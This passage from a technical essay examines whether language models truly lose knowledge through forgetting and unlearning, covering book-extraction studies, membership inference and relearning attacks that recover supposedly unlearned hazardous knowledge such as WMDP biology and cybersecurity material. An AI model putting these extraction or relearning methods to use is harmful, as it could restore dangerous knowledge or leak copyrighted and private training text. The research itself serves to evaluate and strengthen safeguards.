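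This reasoning doesn't show which facts are missing. A developer could train the same small model on one specialist subject, and the million facts of the opening example would fit in a quarter of its capacity. For a large model, the capacity limit can't show that the subject is absent. The model with seven billion parameters could be more than 99% full of other material and still have room for the whole subject. Even if it were completely full, the subject might be part of what it had stored.

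A developer can't use a capacity calculation to show that a large model lacks a small body of dangerous knowledge. The calculation is more useful for a model too small to hold much knowledge, but few people would seek expert help from such a model.

### Facts a model can work out

Even an exact count of stored facts would not measure what a model can do, because models can also use facts they read in a prompt or derive from other facts. Their ability to derive facts is limited. Li compared 30 pairs of models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off, and found that reasoning raised accuracy on the probes by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The gain was largest on moderately obscure questions and disappeared on the most obscure tier.

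Much knowledge is less arbitrary than a founding year, so it may be possible to infer it from other information. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could state whether the coin was biased. Others, trained only on input-output pairs from a mathematical function, could write down its definition. These conclusions appeared nowhere in the training data, so a model may still be able to infer a fact after every document that states it is deleted.

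The same problem affects unlearning. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) invented a network of 100 people with 400 family relationships. If a model unlearns that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child but still knows that Xavier Ross is her husband and Wyatt's father, anyone can derive the missing fact, because the experiment's rules treat a husband's child as the wife's too. Wu and colleagues count a fact as deeply unlearned only if it can't be derived from the remaining facts by a fixed set of rules. Meeting that standard for one relationship can require removing more than ten others.

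One study tested four unlearning methods on four models with up to eight billion parameters, removing one fact at a time and averaging the results over 55 facts. The methods could remove the target fact alone with little damage. However, none could remove at least 80% of the supporting facts that also had to be removed while keeping at least 80% of everything else. The best result kept 77% of everything else.

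Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, looked for the same effect in 200 real facts that each of two models had already learned. After unlearning, they collected related facts that remained in the model, and a second AI model rated from 0 to 5 how strongly these supported the target fact. In most cases, unlearning looked at least 20% less effective by this measure than when measured on the target fact alone. The difference was often small where unlearning had also destroyed much of the related knowledge.

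Some of these inferences are weak. After unlearning that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, one model still retained the claims that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. Those claims make the deleted fact plausible but don't establish it. The judging model was also given the target fact, and checking whether evidence supports a given claim is easier than coming up with the claim. An attacker who doesn't know the answer may therefore recover less than these ratings suggest.

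If supporting facts are the problem, a developer could remove them too, but this can damage the model's other knowledge and its reasoning. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tested this on two newer models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, with facts from the Harry Potter novels. They searched for chains of facts that support each target and scored how thoroughly unlearning broke those chains, with 1 as a complete break. With one method, unlearning only the targets gave Gemma a score of 0.39 and left its answers to 93% of neighboring questions unchanged. Unlearning every supporting fact they had found as well raised the score to almost 1 but left only 20% of the neighboring answers unchanged. With two other methods, unlearning the supporting facts reduced Gemma's score on a general reasoning test to zero.

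Wang and colleagues then removed just enough facts to cut each chain, preferring those the model had lower confidence in. With the method from the first comparison, Gemma scored 0.58 and kept 84% of neighboring answers unchanged. Qwen did better, scoring 0.88 and keeping 89%. This approach became less effective as the number of targets grew, with Qwen's average score across five methods falling from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200.

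These are hard cases, because Wang and colleagues' main comparison used the 100 facts with the most supporting chains, from a story full of family ties. None of the three groups tested hazardous knowledge, which may have fewer supporting chains or more. All three judged forgetting by the models' answers, so some supporting facts that appeared to be gone may only have been suppressed.

Links between facts also affect the opening estimate, which assumed that the million facts were unrelated. Someone who knows the parents, spouse and sex of everyone in a family tree can work out the siblings, aunts and nephews without memorizing them separately. A subject whose facts are closely linked can therefore take up far fewer bits than the number of facts suggests, which makes it even easier to fit in a large model.

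## Which facts and passages do models keep, and does later training displace them?

A model with room for a subject may still not have kept it, because everything else in the training data competes for the same space. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold about 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per training token. A 100-token passage would get about a fifth of a bit on average, too little to record the answer to one yes-or-no question about it. The model can't store most of its training text, which takes up about 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times what the model can hold. No method compresses ordinary text that far.

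This average doesn't show how the model divides its capacity across its training data. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters. Stored uncompressed at 8 bits per character, it would take about 2.2 million bits, less than 0.01% of the model's capacity. The model could hold about 13,000 books of that length word for word and nothing from the rest of its training data.

### Whole books in the weights

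Researchers identify which passages a model has stored by trying to extract them, which means getting the model to output training text so closely and at such length that chance can't explain the match. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. They picked 100 of the books at random. The other 100 included famous titles, obscure ones and works by authors suing Meta.

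Cooper and colleagues gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of 50 probabilities, one per token, so it is tiny unless each one is close to 1. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would produce the whole continuation only 0.5% of the time. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%, which means the next 50 tokens can be encoded in at most about 10 bits using the model's probabilities.

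They repeated the test from a new starting point every 10 characters through each book. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one extracted continuation.

Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, could continue only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages. Yet it had stored nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, and its coverage of the first Harry Potter novel was about 96%. Given only the first few words of that novel's first chapter, it generated a nearly exact copy of the entire 304-page book. For most of the 200 books, little or nothing was extractable from any model. These included *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. The table gives coverage at a stricter threshold, a probability of at least 1%, for three models trained on Books3.

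| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Capacity can't explain the difference between the first two rows, since the models are almost the same size. It also can't explain why coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49% in Llama 3.1 70B but only 4% and 6% in DeepSeek and Qwen models of similar size. Cooper and colleagues attribute such differences to training choices, and add that researchers don't fully understand why a model memorizes some texts and not others.

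Models probably keep some passages partly because copies appear elsewhere on the web. The seven largest models had all stored the same two stretches of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and both contain famous quotations that are widespread online. Microsoft's Phi 4, which did not train on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce only a few widely quoted passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including quotations from the King James Bible and a Barack Obama speech.

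Cooper and colleagues also ran the test on books published after the Llama models had finished training. In one 2025 novel, every continuation had a probability below 10⁻¹³ percent, except in the copyright notice and popular quotations. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the passages they counted as extracted.

### Inexact copies and model size

A test that requires an exact match fails if the model changes one comma. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, much the same team (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) also counted continuations that differed from the original by up to five inserted, deleted or substituted tokens out of 50. Two substitutions alone allow more than a trillion variants, so the team searched for the most probable ones and added up their probabilities. The totals are lower bounds because the search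 can miss some variants.

Researchers tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data. The usual method, which takes the model's most probable token at every step and requires an exact match, extracted 0.61% of the passages. Counting exact continuations by their probability raised this to 1.42%, and including near misses raised it to 2.57%. The usual method therefore found less than a quarter of what the model could reproduce exactly or nearly exactly.

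The gap between exact and near-exact extraction widened with model size. On *The Great Gatsby*, the number of extractable passages rose from 240 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 535 in the 13-billion version and 4,324 in the 70-billion version. An exact-match test would have missed 76 of the smallest model's passages and 1,606 of the largest model's. For most of those 1,606, the sampling rule used made the exact wording impossible, but the model often produced something very close, perhaps with different spacing around a dash.

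The largest model yielded 18 times as many passages as the smallest, although ten times as many parameters should hold only about ten times as many bits. This doesn't contradict the capacity measurements, because a passage counts as extracted only once its probability passes a threshold. A moderate increase in what a model stores about a book can therefore push many passages past that threshold at once.

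### Repetition and rarity

Carlini and colleagues reported that larger models reproduce more of their training text, and that longer prompts elicit more of it. In *Uncovering Latent Memories*, Duan and colleagues (2024) reproduced another earlier finding, that the probability of memorizing a sequence grows with the logarithm of the number of its copies in the training data. Going from 10 copies to 20 therefore raises the probability about as much as going from 100 to 200.

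In ordinary training data, it is hard to tell whether a model memorized a sentence because it was common or because it was simple. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) separated the two by choosing at random which texts to repeat. They inserted book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions into web text between 0 and 256 times each, then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the result. The inserted copies made up 0.08% of the smaller training set.

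Researchers inserted passages from obscure books into the training data, then tested whether the 8-billion-parameter model's predictions could be used to distinguish those passages from similar ones they had left out. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a simple test scored 0.54 for passages that appeared once, 0.56 for 4 copies, 0.73 for 16 and 0.996 for 64. The 8-billion-parameter model memorized texts after fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter model did.

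The number of exposures alone doesn't predict what a model keeps, because the amount of other training text also matters. With the same inserted copies, a model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less on nearly every test than one of the same size trained on 100 billion.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues also compared passages from popular and unpopular books, inserting the same number of copies of each into the training data. They expected the model to memorize the popular books better because people discuss them more online. The smaller model showed no noticeable difference, and the larger one only a slight one. This suggests that Llama 3.1 70B stored *Harry Potter* mainly because much of its text appeared many times in the training data, and less because people discuss it so much online. However, the passages were short and the models much smaller than Llama 3.1 70B, so the comparison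 is only suggestive.

Reworded copies count as exposures here too. When Wei, Godbole and colleagues replaced the repeated biographies with paraphrases, the model could still supply the personal details. For heavily repeated biographies, the larger model trained on paraphrases answered better from a name alone than one trained on exact copies. Removing exact duplicates from training data is therefore an incomplete safeguard. Ntumba reports in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* that researchers at Imperial College London reached the same conclusion.

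A model is less likely to learn a fact that few documents mention, because it is exposed to that fact less often. Among passages that appear equally often in training, however, it may store more about the unusual ones. Morris and colleagues trained a model with 20 million parameters on more deduplicated web text than it could hold, and found that the passages with the rarest words were typically the most memorized. Seventeen of the twenty most memorized passages contained non-English text, such as Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew, although the collection was mostly English. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from its first token.

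Their measure partly guarantees this result, because a general model of text could supply most of what a predictable passage contains. Still, specialist scientific writing is full of rare terms, so a model might retain more of it than of everyday prose after a few exposures, though none of these experiments tested that.

### What failed extraction does not prove

A passage that one prompt fails to extract may still be in the weights. Using 50-token prompts, Cooper and colleagues extracted passages covering about 12.5% of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B. Using 800-token prompts, they extracted nearly 80% from the same weights. Longer prompts gave diminishing returns, and some sections could not be extracted at any length tried, though the model may still have stored something about them.

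The form of the question also affects whether a model appears to know something. In one Hubble experiment, a model was trained on chat logs written by users with assigned personalities. It did little better than guessing when asked which of ten personalities belonged to a username, but it chose correctly up to 34% of the time when asked which of ten usernames belonged to a personality. Testing only the first question would have suggested that the model had not connected usernames with personalities.

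A model can also retain information about a passage without retaining enough to recite it. Membership inference tests whether a given text was in the training data, usually by measuring how well the model predicts it. Morris and colleagues could identify training passages in some of their models with a score of 0.97 out of 1, while extracting none of them. Averages over many passages can hide further leakage. *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that standard extraction rates understate the risk by a factor of up to 2.14.

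Successful extraction can mislead too, since a model may complete a passage from general patterns. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) points out that many extraction tests do not distinguish memory of a particular text from the ability to produce statistically common sequences. When Morris and colleagues trained models on very large collections without duplicates, they could extract training passages no more often than passages the models had never seen. The tests on newly published books are therefore important, because they show that general knowledge of English would not have produced the long continuations that Cooper and colleagues counted.

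Reciting a passage is the wrong test for dangerous knowledge. A student can know what a chemistry textbook teaches without being able to quote a page of it, and the Hubble model trained on paraphrased biographies learned the facts without seeing any wording repeated. Extraction studies are good evidence that a model has stored particular texts, but weak evidence about which facts it lacks.

### Training on more text than a model can hold

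If space is limited, harmless text might displace hazardous text. The closest to a direct test of this with known capacities is by Morris and colleagues, who repeated their capacity experiment with web text instead of random strings. They cut the text into 64-token passages, removed duplicates, and trained models of different sizes on collections of different sizes. Real text requires a comparison model, and they used one trained on much more of it.

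As the collection grew, the total amount a model memorized rose until it neared the model's capacity. After that, the total declined and the model memorized less of each passage. Its predictions on new text got worse as the collection approached the model's capacity and improved rapidly once the collection exceeded it, a pattern called double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store passages separately has to store what they have in common, which also helps it predict passages it has never seen.

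This made membership inference harder. The table shows the results for a model with about 1.6 billion parameters. The middle column gives the model's capacity, at 3.6 bits per parameter, divided by the number of training passages.

| Training passages | Capacity per passage | Membership score (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| 19 million | about 300 bits | 0.96 |
| 77 million | about 73 bits | 0.71 |
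| 171 million | about 33 bits | 0.55 |

The 8-billion-parameter model from the start of this section has about 0.12 bits of capacity for every 64 tokens of training text, far below the last row. Morris and colleagues conclude that for most modern language models, this kind of membership inference can't work on the average passage. It can still work on passages that are repeated. The larger Hubble model was trained on 500 billion tokens, which leaves it about 4 bits per 64 tokens, but the researchers could almost perfectly identify passages that appeared 64 times in the training data.

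The experiment supports the idea that general patterns crowd out the details of particular texts, but it doesn't show a model losing something it had already stored, because each row in the table is a separate model trained from scratch on its own collection. With a fixed number of training steps, a larger collection also means fewer exposures per passage. In the random-string version, the totals for the two largest collections ended below the model's capacity, and Morris and colleagues expected them to rise with more training. Some of the decline with web text may also come from too few exposures rather than a lack of capacity.

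### Forgetting during training

Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained versions of their smaller Hubble model in which the inserted texts appeared during only one part of training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorization of them, although earlier snapshots had. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when the same copies were spread throughout training.

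Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, measured how fast models forget individual training examples. They added made-up examples to a model's training data, then continued training without them and repeatedly tested whether an attacker could still detect or guess them. At first, access to a trained speech recognition model reduced an attacker's uncertainty about which made-up sentence it had seen by 14 bits. After 10,000 more training steps, the reduction was 5.6 bits, which made the sentence about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps, it was about 2 bits, only slightly more than for sentences the model had never seen. A small language model forgot random strings within 10,000 steps.

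Models forgot examples more slowly when they were repeated or unusual. Examples that an image classifier had trained on ten times were easier to identify as training data after 20,000 further steps than examples it had trained on once were after 200. Examples introduced just before a cut in the learning rate also lasted longer, because the later updates were smaller.

Forgetting does not require a model to be full. Jagielski and colleagues found that size had little effect on how quickly their image classifiers forgot, whereas larger models should forget more slowly if lack of space were the main cause. They note that even their smallest model may have had enough room to memorize a great deal. They attribute forgetting to randomness in training, with each random update further obscuring the effect of earlier examples. In a simplified problem, estimating an average from randomly drawn examples,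 they proved an upper limit on how well anyone can tell which of two examples the process saw first. This limit shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of later steps.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) gives clearer evidence that models forget things they have room for. It describes a model that learned 3,000 facts in six successive batches. After training on the other five, the model kept 19.3% of its original recall of the first batch. Its final recall averaged 12.6% across all the facts. The same model recalled 61.2% when it trained on all 3,000 facts at once, so it could hold far more than it kept.

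When half of the training material for each later batch came from earlier batches, the model kept 84.8% of its recall of the first batch, and average recall rose to 31%. Retention therefore depends heavily on whether later training repeats the material. A developer hoping to displace dangerous knowledge would need to keep it out of all later training text, and a broad collection of scientific writing could easily contain it.

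### Gone or only out of reach?

Nearly all of these experiments measure forgetting by what researchers can still detect. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks can't prove a model has forgotten anything. They also tested an attacker who knew the full training data and the exact order in which the model saw it. This attacker could repeat the training with and without a chosen example and tell almost perfectly whether the model had seen it, even after dozens of further passes over the data. The example still affected the weights, but only someone with that knowledge could recognize its effect.

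This doesn't mean the example's content was recoverable. A yes-or-no answer about whether a model saw a given text carries at most one bit, and a hazardous procedure would take many more. But the case shows that whether someone detects a trace depends partly on how much they know. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, similarly notes that an ordinary model's poor performance on a memorized example does not mean that all trace of it is gone.

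Other work has found traces of old training data in language models. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* compares a model to a palimpsest, a parchment erased and rewritten many times on which earlier writing remains visible. It describes tests by Kuditipudi, Huang, Zhu and colleagues in which early training examples left fainter traces than late ones, but the traces did not disappear. Duan and colleagues found that some sequences seemed not to be memorized after the model first trained on them, then surfaced later in training without being repeated. A sequence could therefore seem forgotten in the finished model but remain stored in it. A later version of Duan and colleagues' paper, *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, concentrates on complex sequences that appear only once in training.

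*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen with facts. It builds on Zheng and colleagues (2025), who used the term "spurious forgetting" for a loss of performance that brief training on a few old examples can undo. Palit and colleagues produced forgetting that reversed itself without any old examples.

In one experiment, a small transformer was trained on biographies of two groups of invented people, A and B, until it could recall all the facts. Each question, such as a person's home town, had a separate list of possible answers for each group. The model was then trained only on new people whose answers came from group B's lists. Its recall of group A collapsed before it had learned the new facts. As it learned them, recall of group A partly returned, though the new training data never included those people. Recall of group A then declined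 slowly and did not recover.

They explain this with a simplified memory in which each question has an internal representation, called a key:

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

Here μ is a component that all the keys share, eᵢ is specific to fact i, and α sets how much of each key is shared. Questions about home towns have similar wording, so their keys have a lot in common. Training the model toward the new answers therefore moves its internal states for the old facts in the same direction, at a speed proportional to α. Answers from the other list then score higher than the old answers, but the differences between the internal states for the old facts barely change. At the lowest point of the collapse, the simplified model still ranked the right answer first among those on group A's list for most of the old facts.

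The recovery depends on normalization, a standard step that rescales the signals inside a transformer to a fixed size. Because the size is fixed, a large common shift shrinks the part of the signal that distinguishes one fact from another. This helps at first, while the model's guesses about the new people are wrong anyway, but it hurts once the model has learned the new facts individually. Further training then reverses the shift, and the old facts become readable again. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact keep accumulating, causing the slow decline.

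To test this explanation, Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from the transformer's outputs. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on real text, when they taught it new facts. Its old knowledge recovered as training went on if the new facts were about invented people with random answers, but never recovered if they were about real products and their makers. Even with the product facts, removing one component from each weight update restored most of the old facts, so those facts were still in the weights. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

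Palit and colleagues call only the slow decline catastrophic. Their correction doesn't reverse it, as one would expect if the information was being overwritten, but the facts might instead be hidden in a way the correction can't undo. They designed the simplified model to be extreme, tested only one pretrained model, and expect recovery to be weaker on real data.

The kind of new material made a large difference. When the new people's answers came from both lists, the transformer's recall of both groups declined slowly and steadily, with no collapse or recovery. The same drop in accuracy after further training can therefore mean either that a model is losing its old facts or that it has temporarily lost access to them.

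## How can removed knowledge be told apart from hidden knowledge?

A low score after unlearning, like a low score after ordinary further training, can mean that the knowledge is gone or only hidden. Asking the model more questions can't show which, because questions test only what the model still expresses in its answers. Researchers therefore need a definition of removal based on the weights, and a way to test whether a model meets it.

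### The definition

Deeb and Roger turn their example of a founding year into a formal criterion. Let Y be the year in which the World Health Organization was founded, either 1948 or 1949, as if a coin toss had settled it before training. The trained weights θ then depend partly on Y, and unlearning, U, changes them into new weights U(θ). The information has been removed if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

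I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A person who thinks 1948 and 1949 are equally likely has 1 bit of uncertainty about the year. The mutual information between the weights and the year is 1 bit if a complete analysis of the weights would settle the year, and 0 if it would leave the odds even.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model. It would take many training runs in alternative histories, and an analyst who could find every trace of the answer in billions of numbers. But it is possible to show that the quantity isn't zero, by finding someone who can use the weights to guess better than chance. Suppose a question has k options that look equally likely to anyone without the weights, and an attacker who has them picks the right one with probability p. A standard result, Fano's inequality, then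 gives

I ≥ log₂ k − h(p) − (1 − p) log₂(k − 1)

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). With four options and 60% accuracy, the weights must supply at least 0.4 of the 2 bits needed for each answer.

The criterion is stricter than safety requires. A long list of facts encrypted with a short key still contains nearly all its information by this definition, even though nobody can read it without the key. Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard enough to reach might be sufficient, but they argue that developers tend to overestimate how hard the information is to reach.

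### The split test

In Deeb and Roger's test, the developer unlearns the whole forget set. An attacker then trains the model on a random part of that set and tests it on the rest. If unlearning gave the model a general tendency to withhold this kind of fact, this training should weaken that tendency for the rest of the set as well.

The inference from a successful attack can be written as an equation. Let Y now be the answer to a question in V. Everything the attacker could learn about Y from the unlearned weights and T together is

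I(Y; U(θ), T) = I(Y; T) + I(Y; U(θ) | T)

The first term on the right is the information T gives about Y by itself, and the second is the information the weights add once T is known. Further training computes new weights from the old weights, T and some random numbers, so it cannot produce information about Y that those inputs lack. If the facts are independent, the first term is zero. Any accuracy on V beyond chance must then come from the second term, which means the information was still in the unlearned weights.

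Deeb and Roger summarize the outcome with a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) ÷ (accuracy on V of the original model after training on T)

The original model gets the same training because practice with the question format can raise scores without revealing any hidden facts. A recovery rate of 100% means that unlearning made no lasting difference. Even complete removal leaves the rate above 0%, because a model that guesses among four options gets 25% right. If the original model scores 65%, guessing alone produces a recovery rate of 38%.

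Some papers that use the same test define recovery differently. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) subtracts accuracy before the attack from accuracy after it. This makes a method look better if it never lowered accuracy much, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

### The 2024 results

Deeb and Roger ran most of their tests on Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, using four sets of multiple-choice questions. One set covers the dates of twentieth-century events, another covers groups of MMLU subjects that have little in common, and a third is their filtered version of WMDP. The fourth, Random Birthdays, covers randomly chosen birth years for invented people. They taught the model these birth years by fine-tuning before making it unlearn them.

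The experiments covered three unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model to do worse on the forget set while still doing well on the retain set. RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced along with WMDP, disrupts the internal signals of the model when the model reads forget-set text. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. The main comparison used models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the retain set.

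For the three sets of facts from pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. If the original model scored 65%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 57%, which is four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original score. The held-out sets had only 157 questions each, but Deeb and Roger estimated the uncertainty in accuracy at no more than about 5.5 percentage points.

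Deeb and Roger tested whether the methods left so much knowledge behind because they had to preserve the model's other knowledge. They applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the material the model was meant to retain fell to 25%, no better than guessing. The model still recovered the dates of twentieth-century events after training on T.

On Random Birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. Guessing would give about 25% if the original model answered nearly every question correctly, so little of the knowledge may have returned. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easier to reverse than those made in pretraining. Their explanation is tentative because they had only one dataset of this kind. The result is still a reason to distrust evaluations that teach a model invented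 facts and then show that it can unlearn them.

The researchers also checked whether the test could detect knowledge they knew was still in the model. They taught a model random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning to some of those birthdays by changing only the second half, so the layers that had learned them stayed the same. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays but was 82% on other people's, so unlearning had hidden particular people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general. Training on some of the hidden birthdays raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

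### Are the facts really independent?

If T contains information about V, a rise in accuracy on V after training on T does not show that the weights already held the answers. Deeb and Roger tested this for Random Birthdays by taking a model that had never been trained on any of the birthdays and training it on T. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, not far above guessing. The same check is much harder for facts from pretraining, because it requires a capable language model that was never trained on text about the twentieth century.

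Made-up facts can be related in ways their creators didn't intend. For *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote multiple-choice questions about the 200 fictitious authors in TOFU, a popular unlearning benchmark. They trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU, on some of the questions. Its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, although it had never seen the answers. Feng and colleagues attribute this to accidental correlations in the data.

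Multiple-choice questions about real subjects may have the same problem. In WMDP's biology questions, the longest answer is right unusually often, so a model could learn from T to choose it and do better on V without recovering any biology. This could inflate the WMDP result, but it is less likely to explain the result for the dates, where all the options are years.

Feng and colleagues also found that the apparent return of knowledge can depend on how researchers read the model's answer. After further training, unlearned models regained their original accuracy on WMDP biology when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. They regained much less when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers' wording, particularly if they had been unlearned with negative preference optimization (NPO). Researchers should therefore score the original and unlearned models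 in the same way. Even then, a high score in one format doesn't guarantee that the model could explain the answer.

Long prompts can also supply information. In earlier work by Łucki and colleagues, a computer-optimized prompt of 100 tokens raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP biology to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues estimate that such a prompt can carry about 1,500 bits, and that the model's correct answers amount to about 1,430 bits. The prompt would need to contain even less than that, since a model gets a quarter of the answers right by guessing. By the formula above, about 380 bits could be enough for 55% accuracy on 1,300 questions.

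This shows only that the prompt was large enough to hold the answers. Łucki and colleagues optimized the prompt on fewer than ten questions, which couldn't have supplied the answers to the others, though the procedure also used the original model. Feng and colleagues did show that a prompt can add knowledge. They optimized a prompt on a small model that had memorized the WMDP biology answers, then gave it to an ordinary copy of the model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

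### Newer methods on the same test

The 88% figure is for methods from 2024, and some later methods do much better. Sondej and Yang (2025) offer an explanation for the earlier failures in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. A model can become less likely to name Paris as the capital of France because it has lost that fact, or because it has become worse at handling capitals or sentences of that form. They calculated that one unlearning step aimed at the Paris fact would affect the model's knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as strongly as the Paris fact itself.

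On this account, most of the damage is to machinery that many facts share. Training on T repairs that machinery, which makes the facts in V readable again. Palit and colleagues give a similar account of ordinary forgetting, in which a shared shift makes old facts unreadable without erasing them.

Sondej and Yang tested the idea on 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same retraining. They noted the point where the model's error on retained text had risen by 0.1%. Retraining could undo the unlearning that happened after that point, but not what happened before it. They argue that this explains the 2024 result, because Deeb and Roger allowed 5% disruption. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since the 0.1% refers to prediction error and the 5% to accuracy. Before each update to the weights, Sondej and Yang's own method, CIR, filters out the components that many texts share.

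In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the split test with old and new unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell below shows the score on the forget set after unlearning, followed by the score on V after training on T. Scores are the average probability, in percent, that the model gave to the correct option.

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Twentieth-century dates |
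|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.1, then 57.0 | 29.0, then 69.0 | 46.1, then 64.0 |
| RMU | 28.7, then 54.6 | 26.7, then 49.8 | 33.0, then 64.3 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2, then 37.2 | 22.1, then 29.7 | 32.7, then 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9, then 31.6 | 22.8, then 26.4 | 25.9, then 30.9 |

Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set, ends up scoring higher than the original model in biology. Training on T evidently raises scores for reasons unrelated to recovering what was unlearned, so the recovery rate compares two models that have both had that training. Subtracting scores can also mislead. On the dates, gradient ascent and RMU both end at about 64%, but gradient ascent looks better because its score rises by 18 points, compared with 31 for RMU.

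The last two methods alter the output of the feed-forward layers. Xiao and colleagues' addition, MCU, directs the change away from the main patterns in the model's internal signals and toward minor ones. With all three components, the scores after retraining are close to the 25% expected from guessing. The method works less well on some other models, such as Qwen3-8B, where the cybersecurity score returned to 36.4%.

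A model could also fail to recover because it is damaged. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, found that methods with similar forgetting scores can do very different amounts of damage elsewhere, and they warn that large changes inside a model don't prove that it has lost the knowledge. General damage doesn't seem to explain Xiao and colleagues' results, since the model in the last row still scored about 64% on MMLU, compared with 65.1% originally.

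The results still don't show that the information is gone. Xiao and colleagues explain their method's success with a simplified analysis of training, in which retraining quickly reverses changes to the main patterns because many examples push in the same direction. Changes to the minor patterns reverse slowly or not at all because examples push in different directions. For this reason, this kind of retraining could fail to bring the facts back even if the weights still held them. Xiao and colleagues also used resistance to the same retraining to choose the method's main setting, although a range of settings did about as well.

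In another attack, they trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's internal signals on T. It then scored 28.7% on V for cybersecurity and 28.0% for biology. They consider this a stronger attack, but for cybersecurity it recovered less than ordinary retraining. Deeb and Roger had already described a case that the split test would probably miss. If each fact is hidden in a different part of the network, training the model to reveal some facts may not reveal the others.

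### Matching a model that never learned

The split test needs separate facts, so it can't be used for a skill such as reading a language. Researchers could instead measure how quickly an unlearned model regains the skill, but Deeb and Roger object that speed means little without a baseline. Researchers can't tell whether a thousand training steps is fast unless they know how many a model would need to learn the skill from scratch.

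In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second one on the English text alone. The second, which they call the oracle, is the baseline for perfect removal of Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's next-token probabilities on both English and Korean text, which brought the difference between the two models' predictions close to zero.

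The bilingual model had now lost its Korean, judging by any test of its answers on such text. But when Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned much faster than the oracle. The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which the models were meant to keep addition and subtraction and lose multiplication and division.

Lee and colleagues tested whether learning to imitate the oracle had itself made the bilingual model quicker to learn. They trained a third model, which started from random weights, to imitate the oracle in the same way. It learned about as slowly as the oracle, so the bilingual model's advantage came from what was already in its weights before the imitation training. They go on to use imitation by a model with random starting weights as a method of removal.

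This is strong evidence that identical answers don't imply identical weights. The bilingual model may have retained Korean words and grammar, or only some internal structure that makes Korean easier to learn. The models were also tiny, and Korean, the language the bilingual model was supposed to lose, made up half of its training text. Hazardous material makes up a far smaller share of a commercial model's training data.

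### Counting the bits that training supplies

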